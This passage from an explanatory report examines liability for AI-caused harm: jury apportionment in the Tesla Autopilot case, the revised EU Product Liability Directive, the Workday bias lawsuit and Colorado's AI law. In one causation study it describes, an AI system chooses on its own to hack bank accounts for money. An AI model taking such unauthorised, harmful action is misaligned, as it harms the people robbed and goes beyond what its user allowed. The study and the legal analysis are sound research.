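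A good legal argument supports the stricter standard. When an employee causes harm at work, the employer is normally liable for the employee's entire share. In one Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury assigned 19 percent to an employee and 45 percent to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64 percent put the employer over the state's 60 percent threshold for joint and several liability. An AI system's share could push a deployer past a threshold in the same way, but only if the verdict form had a line for the system. In *Benavides*, any blame on Autopilot clearly belonged to Tesla, because the plaintiffs had sued over a defective product that Tesla made.

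In the third phase, participants rarely changed their answers enough to cross a legal threshold. Those who did gave reasons that mentioned neither the rule nor the money. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without much risk that jurors would distort their findings in response. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because no participant met an injured person or had to agree with 11 other jurors. The experiment also treats the company behind the AI as a single party, so it provides no evidence about how jurors would divide fault between a model developer and the clinic that used its model.

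### Causation and blame on separate scales

Jurors give each party one number on a verdict form. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants in Britain and the United States instead gave each party separate scores from 0 to 100 for causation, blame and foreseeability. They also estimated how likely the harm would have been without that party. All five experiments used a story in which someone loses money because an AI system or a person hacks bank accounts.

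The second experiment, with about 160 people, compared three versions. In the misuse version, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking banks. In the second, the user only asks it to make money, and the AI chooses the crime. In the third, the AI also chooses the goal. The table below rescales the average scores so that the user's and the AI's add up to 100, as they would on a verdict form.

| Version of the story | User's share by the but-for answers | User's share by causation | User's share by blame |
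|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 49% | 57% | 65% |
| User sets the goal, AI chooses the hacking | 42% | 39% | 40% |
| AI chooses both | 42% | 38% | 40% |

When the user ordered the crime, participants thought the user and the AI were about equally necessary to the harm, but they rated the user as more of a cause and blamed the user even more heavily. A single percentage would not show these differences, which would be worth about $20 million on damages of $129 million. When the AI chose the crime, the ratings for necessity, cause and blame were nearly the same.

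Participants also attributed more causation to a person than to an AI for the same decision. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a person decided to hack the banks, the person scored about 92 for causation, compared with about 80 for the AI in the original roles.

The fourth experiment added a developer that had either skipped its safety tests or ignored a warning from them. Participants saw the developer as a major cause about equally in both cases, although a court would normally treat ignoring a known danger as worse. Adding the developer lowered the user's scores but hardly changed the AI's. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen the crime, this description alone cut the user's causation score from 51 to 25, although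 the user had done the same thing.

This last result may be the most important for lawyers. The scores did not have to add up to 100, so participants could have rated the extra component without lowering the user's score. If real jurors think the same way, the shares of fault they assign may depend on how many parties the verdict form lists and how finely the lawyers divide up the system. However, the stories were short and stated every fact as certain, and a trial gives jurors much more to think about.

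### What 33 percent measures

Under American law, jurors dividing fault are supposed to consider both causation and blame. The factors listed in the American Law Institute's restatement on apportionment are the nature of each party's conduct, including its awareness of the risk, and the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. The restatement gives no formula for combining them.

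If the crash needed both the defect and McGee's inattention, removing either would have prevented all the harm. Shapley shares would then be 50 percent each, and Tesla would owe $64.5 million. The jury may have chosen 33 percent because it blamed McGee more, or because it doubted that a better design would have prevented the crash. If a better design had a 66 percent chance of preventing it, Tesla's Shapley share would be exactly 33 percent, without any judgement about blame.

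Tesla suspects a third influence on how the jurors divided fault, and it wants a new trial partly because they heard about the missing data, Musk's predictions and other Autopilot accidents. If the way Tesla searched its servers for the data in 2023 angered the jurors enough to raise its share of the fault, that share partly reflects Tesla's conduct in the lawsuit, which cannot have caused a crash in 2019.

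Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that jurors are better at ranking parties by fault than at measuring how much their fault differs. The researchers asked participants whether each party had helped cause the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. When participants answered yes to more of these questions for one party than for another, they gave that party at least as much fault in 84 percent of comparisons, compared with 58 percent if the shares were shuffled at random. But when their answers for two parties were identical, the shares were within ten points of each other only 37 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent at random. The verdict is therefore fairly good evidence that McGee was more at fault than Tesla, but poor evidence that Tesla's share should have been 33 percent rather than 23 or 43. Each ten-point difference would change Tesla's damages by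 $12.9 million.

Unlike Tesla's 33 percent share of fault, RWE's 0.38 percent share of industrial emissions would be the same if the company had been careful, careless or dishonest. A court has to decide separately whether RWE did anything wrong, whereas a jury judges the conduct and divides the damages in one step. Colorado's new AI law, which divides fault between developers and deployers, will require the same kind of judgement as a jury's. Nobody can recalculate the result of such a judgement, including the split between Meta and YouTube. To find out how stable Tesla's 33 percent is, lawyers would have to present the same evidence to a few dozen mock juries and compare their answers.

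## New rules on proof and shared fault in Europe and Colorado

The European Union's new law mainly changes what claimants have to prove about injuries caused by defective products, while Colorado's mainly changes how defendants divide the damages for discrimination in automated decisions. The two laws are due to take effect within a month of each other.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that companies first supply or put to use in the EU after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 settled that date. Older products stay under the old rules, but a chatbot launched in November 2026 could come under the new ones if a later update changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

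A directive requires national governments to pass certain laws, and a claimant generally cannot enforce it against a company until they do. The deadline is 9 December. Austria looks certain to miss it, because its government had not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Until Austria passes the required law, its judges can interpret existing law to fit the Directive only as far as the wording allows.

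### Software as a product

American courts are still unsure whether software is a product, but EU law now treats it as one, whether it runs on the buyer's device or the developer's servers. The recitals (opening explanatory notes) of the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) name AI systems and treat their developers as manufacturers.

Manufacturers are liable even if no one was careless. The injured person has to show that the product was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Judges must consider foreseeable use, including a user's lapse of concentration, and a warning cannot make a defective design safe. Tesla's argument that George McGee ignored its warnings would therefore carry less weight in Europe than it did in Miami. A company that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour also remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

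But information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not defective even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when the author meant minutes. A chatbot's developer could argue that a dangerous reply is information too. It seems more natural to treat the software that composed the reply as the product, but judges will have to separate the software from the information it produces, much as Judge Conway had to separate design from ideas in the Character.AI case.

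The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault if the agent injures a customer, but the customer cannot claim under the Directive if the agent loses their money. Hugging Face could not have claimed under it either, because only individuals can.

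### The model underneath the product

If the clinic with the triage assistant were in Europe, the software firm would be the manufacturer and the model would be a component. The patient could also sue the model's developer if a defect in the model made the assistant defective. The clinic would count as a manufacturer only if it had put its own name on the assistant. Otherwise, the patient would have to sue the clinic under national negligence law.

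If an injured person cannot find a responsible company based in the EU, they can ask the distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. A distributor that fails to answer within a month becomes liable. This gives sellers a good reason to know where their software came from, but it does not help a victim who does not know which product was involved.

A company counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies someone else's product without the maker's involvement and then supplies or uses it commercially. Product safety law sometimes defines a substantial modification. Where it does not, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create or increase a danger. A firm that removes a model's safeguards using very little computing should count as a manufacturer under this test, even though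 the AI Act's one-third rule would not cover it.

The modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not change. This is straightforward if it replaced a car's brakes and the defect is in the original airbags. But fine-tuning can alter every parameter in a model, so the modifier would instead have to show that the original model gave the same dangerous answers just as often.

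The original developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release. It cannot use this defence for a defect in software still under its control, and a company that can send out updates normally has control. OpenAI could not use the defence for a flaw that one of its updates introduced into ChatGPT, or for the lack of an update that safety required. Developers of open-weight models have a better chance of using it, because they cannot update the copies people have already downloaded.

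The Directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a small model is not liable under it. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away a model's weights and sells access to the same model on its own servers. Supply can be commercial even when the product is free. Some open-weight licences also restrict what users may do, so those models may not fit the recitals' description of open-source software as free for anyone to use, change and share. A firm that builds an exempt model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects, so the injured person usually still has someone to sue.

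### Disclosure and the five presumptions

A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The Directive keeps that rule but makes it easier to satisfy. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court must be able to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its records and present them in a form that a non-specialist can follow. It can ask the court to protect its trade secrets and can also seek evidence from the claimant.

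The judge must then presume part of the case in five situations.

| What has happened | What the judge presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
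| The product was defective, and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions, but the first would have changed the dispute over Tesla's missing crash data. Judge Bloom refused to treat the defect as proven when Tesla failed to produce the snapshot, largely because she saw too little evidence of intent, which the European presumption does not mention.

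The disclosure duty covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a developer that deletes its chat logs after 30 days may have nothing to disclose. Under the recitals, a product that lacks logging equipment required by law breaks a safety rule and is presumed defective, but this presumption does not apply where no law requires logs. It is also unclear whether a court could make a developer run new tests on an old model, since the recitals refer to compiling or classifying existing evidence.

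The presumption for difficult cases is clearly meant to cover AI. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complexity. According to them, a claimant need not explain how an AI system works, or even how its workings make the causal link harder to establish. How much this helps claimants will depend on each country's standard of proof. In Ireland a claimant ordinarily has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, so a rule that accepts a "likely" cause may change little. German judges normally have to be convinced to a degree that silences reasonable doubt, so the same rule could decide a case there.

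### The patient's claim in a European court

Suppose the clinic is in an EU country that has passed the new rules, and the software firm launched its triage assistant in 2027. The patient sues both developers for €1 million.

The patient starts with the message, the clinic's record that the assistant marked it as routine, the hospital file, and a letter in which a cardiologist describes the symptoms as typical of a heart attack. This evidence should make the claim plausible. The court then orders the software firm to hand over its version history, its test results and the assistant's rankings of similar messages, with other patients' names removed.

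The records show that the assistant marked 12 of every 100 messages about heart attacks as routine. Nurses who read the same messages made that mistake twice. The judge decides that patients are entitled to expect better and finds the assistant defective. If the firm had refused to produce the records, the judge would have presumed that the assistant was defective.

On causation, ordinary statistics would leave the patient just short. Nurses would have missed 2 of the 12 messages anyway, so the defect accounts for 10 of the 12 mistakes. Late treatment accounts for 15 of every 25 cases of permanent damage, as in the earlier example. The probability that the defect caused this patient's damage is

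10/12 × 15/25 = 50 percent.

In California, a 50 percent probability that the software caused the harm is an even balance, so the patient loses without other evidence. In Europe, the judge can presume the causal link, because permanent heart damage is a typical result of software that delays treatment for heart attacks. The software firm must then disprove the link, and the same 50 percent probability is not enough to do so.

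The firm could still argue that the harm is not typical of the defect, since 10 of the 25 patients would have suffered it even with prompt treatment. It might also rely on a scan showing that the damage was complete before the message arrived, or on the clinic's log showing that the receptionist had already booked the appointment when the ranking appeared. It cannot rely on its contract, under which a nurse should have checked every ranking. If the clinic skipped that check, this does not reduce the firm's liability, because a manufacturer owes the same amount even when a third party is also at fault.

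The model developer has its own defence, because a component maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions it received. Suppose the software firm had told the model to reserve "urgent" for patients who mention a heart attack by name. An engineer could run the messages with and without that line. If the model misses 12 urgent messages with the line and 2 without it, the developer has good evidence that its model was not to blame.

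Either company could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Showing reasonable care would not be enough, because courts would consider the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not just what the company knew or what its competitors usually checked. The defence would probably fail here, since anyone could have found the problem by running a few thousand messages. It is more likely to succeed for a strange behaviour that appears only after months of use. Countries may, however, restrict or abolish the defence for particular types of product.

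If both developers are liable and the patient bears 10 percent of the fault for waiting two days, the patient can collect the full €900,000 from either. The developer that pays can then pursue the other under national law. In the California version, the model developer could have owed $620,000. The European rule would have made an even bigger difference in the Miami case. If a European court had found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the two victims the whole $129 million regardless of McGee's share of the fault, because he was a third party to them.

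### Who gains and who loses from the presumptions

Manufacturers can fairly object that they may pay for harm they did not cause. A firm that could not rebut the presumption would pay every patient in this position, although the defect caused only half of the injuries. But under the doubling-of-risk rule the firm would pay none of them, which is an equally large error in the other direction. An advantage of the European rule is that it puts the cost of uncertainty on the party that can reduce it by testing its product and keeping records. Chambers also points out that manufacturers typically know far more about how their products work than the people those products injure.

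The new liability matters more than the AI Act for small software firms, according to Januschewsky, who works in communications in Austria and is about to beta test an email app built with Anthropic's Claude Code. Under the Directive, a company that integrates a small software maker's component can agree not to recover compensation from that maker. The injured person can still sue the small maker directly, and someone who sells an app straight to the public has no larger company to share the cost with. Insurance is the obvious answer, if insurers will offer it at a price such firms can afford.

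The Directive's main weakness for claimants is that it does not cover some harms, such as fraud by an AI agent or rejection by hiring software. People harmed in these ways must rely on other national laws, usually without the new disclosure rights and presumptions. Another proposal would have helped some of them.

### The AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have covered any kind of damage that national law recognised, and it could have applied to deployers as well as developers. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some circumstances, presumed that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. A claimant would still have had to prove the fault and show that the output caused the damage.

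The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover the testing and development of AI too. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member, also wants a renewed approach to liability, and discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

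Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation. The AI Act tells companies how to behave and lets regulators fine them, but it gives an injured person no right to damages. Kokalari's argument is therefore stronger against more safety rules than against liability. The break-in at Hugging Face is a good example of the gap in liability law, since the Directive would not cover it. Stanciuc reports that even Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

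### How an American court reached a software vendor

The European product rules exclude the complaint of Derek Mobley, an American job seeker. Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* summarizes his claim that screening tools from Workday, a California company, discriminated by race, age and disability. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's software and that all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggests that no person had read the application.

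Employment law mainly governs employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. Mobley first argued that Workday was an employment agency because it controlled access to jobs. Lin dismissed that version of the complaint in January 2024, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Mobley then added two theories, that Workday was an indirect employer or that it was the employers' agent (Law and the Workplace, 2024). In July 2024 Lin let the case continue on the agent theory, because federal discrimination laws cover an employer's agents and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had handed Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting applicants.

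According to Epstein Becker Green, Lin asked the lawyers beforehand whether anybody would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold employers a tool that screened out everyone who had attended a historically black college. If only employers could be sued, those who didn't know about the filter might have a defence to a claim of intentional discrimination, and the vendor, which did know, would not be liable.

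In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law and a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in their work history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says its technology assesses only qualifications and its tools do not make hiring decisions.

None of these rulings establishes that the software discriminated against anyone, and the parties are now disputing whether it did. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and not to let the other claims proceed as class actions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's case. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people in the group, and it calls itself "a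 software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Two companies built the three features in dispute, and each employer chooses whether to switch them on. The claimants' expert had no data on applicants' ages and declined to give an opinion on causation.

Workday also points out that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But applicants could report much the same results even if the tool were biased. If 1 in 100 older applicants normally gets the job and a biased tool halves that to 1 in 200, their rejection rate rises only from 99 to 99.5 percent, and almost every individual still reports a rejection. To detect the difference, an expert would need the ages and results of many thousands of applicants at both groups of employers. Workday's complaint about the missing age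 data is therefore much more damaging than its comparison of what individuals reported. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### Colorado's division by relative fault

Colorado's governor signed *Senate Bill 26-189* on 14 May 2026. The act replaces a broader 2024 AI law and covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It creates no new right to sue, but leaves both developers and deployers open to liability under the state's existing discrimination laws and requires courts to decide each party's share of the fault.

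Suppose an employer in Denver uses a developer's ranking tool as intended, the tool discriminates against an applicant, and a court sets damages at $200,000. If the employer is 60 percent at fault and the developer 40 percent, the employer owes $120,000 and the developer owes $80,000. The act does not create joint and several liability, but it preserves any that existing law permits. If existing law permits none and the employer is bankrupt, the applicant collects only the developer's $80,000.

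A developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to. If the employer had used an interview-scheduling tool to rank candidates, the developer would owe nothing under this section. This limit is reasonable. A use that the developer advertised counts even if the manual forbids it, which largely prevents a developer from avoiding liability by printing a narrow purpose in the manual while its sales staff promise more.

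A company that makes a general-purpose chatbot can avoid the act's rules more easily, because the act does not apply to the chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for such decisions and its usage policy prohibits that use. An employer that ignores the policy and asks the chatbot to rank applicants would probably face the claim alone.

Software contracts often make the customer cover the vendor's legal costs, which could undo a court's division of liability. Colorado therefore voids clauses that protect a developer or deployer from liability for its own discriminatory acts. In the Denver example, the developer would have to pay its $80,000 even if the employer had promised to cover it. The developer can still enforce such a promise if the employer used the tool for an unintended purpose and the developer had supplied the documentation the act requires. Insurance against this liability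 also remains legal. Holland & Knight (2026) say contracts with AI vendors need immediate review because of the change.

The division applies only under state law. In 1981 the US Supreme Court held that an employer that owes back pay for discrimination under federal law cannot recover part of it from a union that shared responsibility. A vendor held liable as an employer's agent in a case like Mobley's might likewise be unable to recover a share from the employer.

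### Notices, objections and a pending lawsuit

Colorado's act does help people identify the software and its developer. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must describe the software's role and explain how to request more information, including the software's name, version and developer. Developers and deployers must keep compliance records for three years. Many people in the Workday case do not know whether the software scored them, and they would have learned from such a notice whom to investigate.

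A deployer may leave trade secrets out of the notice if it tells the applicant that it has done so, and it can pass on only what the developer has supplied. The act does not clearly require anyone to keep a working copy of the old version, which an expert would need to rerun the ranking. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, so claimants can reasonably complain that they have no way to enforce their right to the information. Until 2030, a company usually gets 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can act.

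Business groups mostly object to the cost and timing. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies should have at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general has promised to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replies that this promise is not binding. The case for delay seems fair for the notices, which require new procedures, but less persuasive for the division of fault, since discrimination was already illegal. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* adds that banking and technology groups fear conflicts with other laws.

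Crenshaw also wants to narrow the draft rules' presumption about when software has materially influenced a decision. That presumption is the closest Colorado comes to the European approach. Material influence is one condition for a developer's liability, so a broad presumption could make it easier for rejected applicants to hold the developer liable.

A lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may delay the act. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reported that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the earlier law on 27 April 2026. In May, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) warned that the challenge could delay the new law too. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that in early October the suit was continuing and enforcement was still suspended. The April order concerned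 the law that Colorado has since replaced, so it does not by itself determine whether the new law can be enforced in January. If an order restrained only the attorney general, judges in private discrimination suits might still be free to apply the rule on relative fault.

### Easier proof or a fixed division

| Question | European Union | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| What harm does the law cover? | Injury, and damage to private property or data | Discrimination in important decisions |
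| How does the victim find the developer? | A distributor must name a supplier or pay | The deployer must name the developer on request |
| Who has to prove causation? | The claimant, with presumptions that can shift the burden | The claimant, under existing law |
| How much can one company have to pay? | The whole sum | Normally its own share, unless existing law allows more |
| What if the deployer misused the product? | A manufacturer of a defective product still pays in full | The developer pays nothing if the use was not one it had intended or promoted |
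| Can contracts move the cost? | Between companies, but not onto the victim | Not for a company's own discrimination, with an exception for unintended use |

Colorado's act would not help the clinic's patient, nor would the Directive help Mobley. Neither law goes as far as New York's climate act, which settled causation in advance.

The European rules help a claimant with weak evidence more than Colorado's do, because the division of damages matters only after someone has proved that the software did harm. Developers may prefer Colorado's approach because it gives such claimants less help and limits what developers pay for other people's mistakes. But relative fault there is as hard to predict as the split between Tesla and its driver was. A European developer that pays in full will face the same uncertainty later, when it asks a court to make the other companies contribute.
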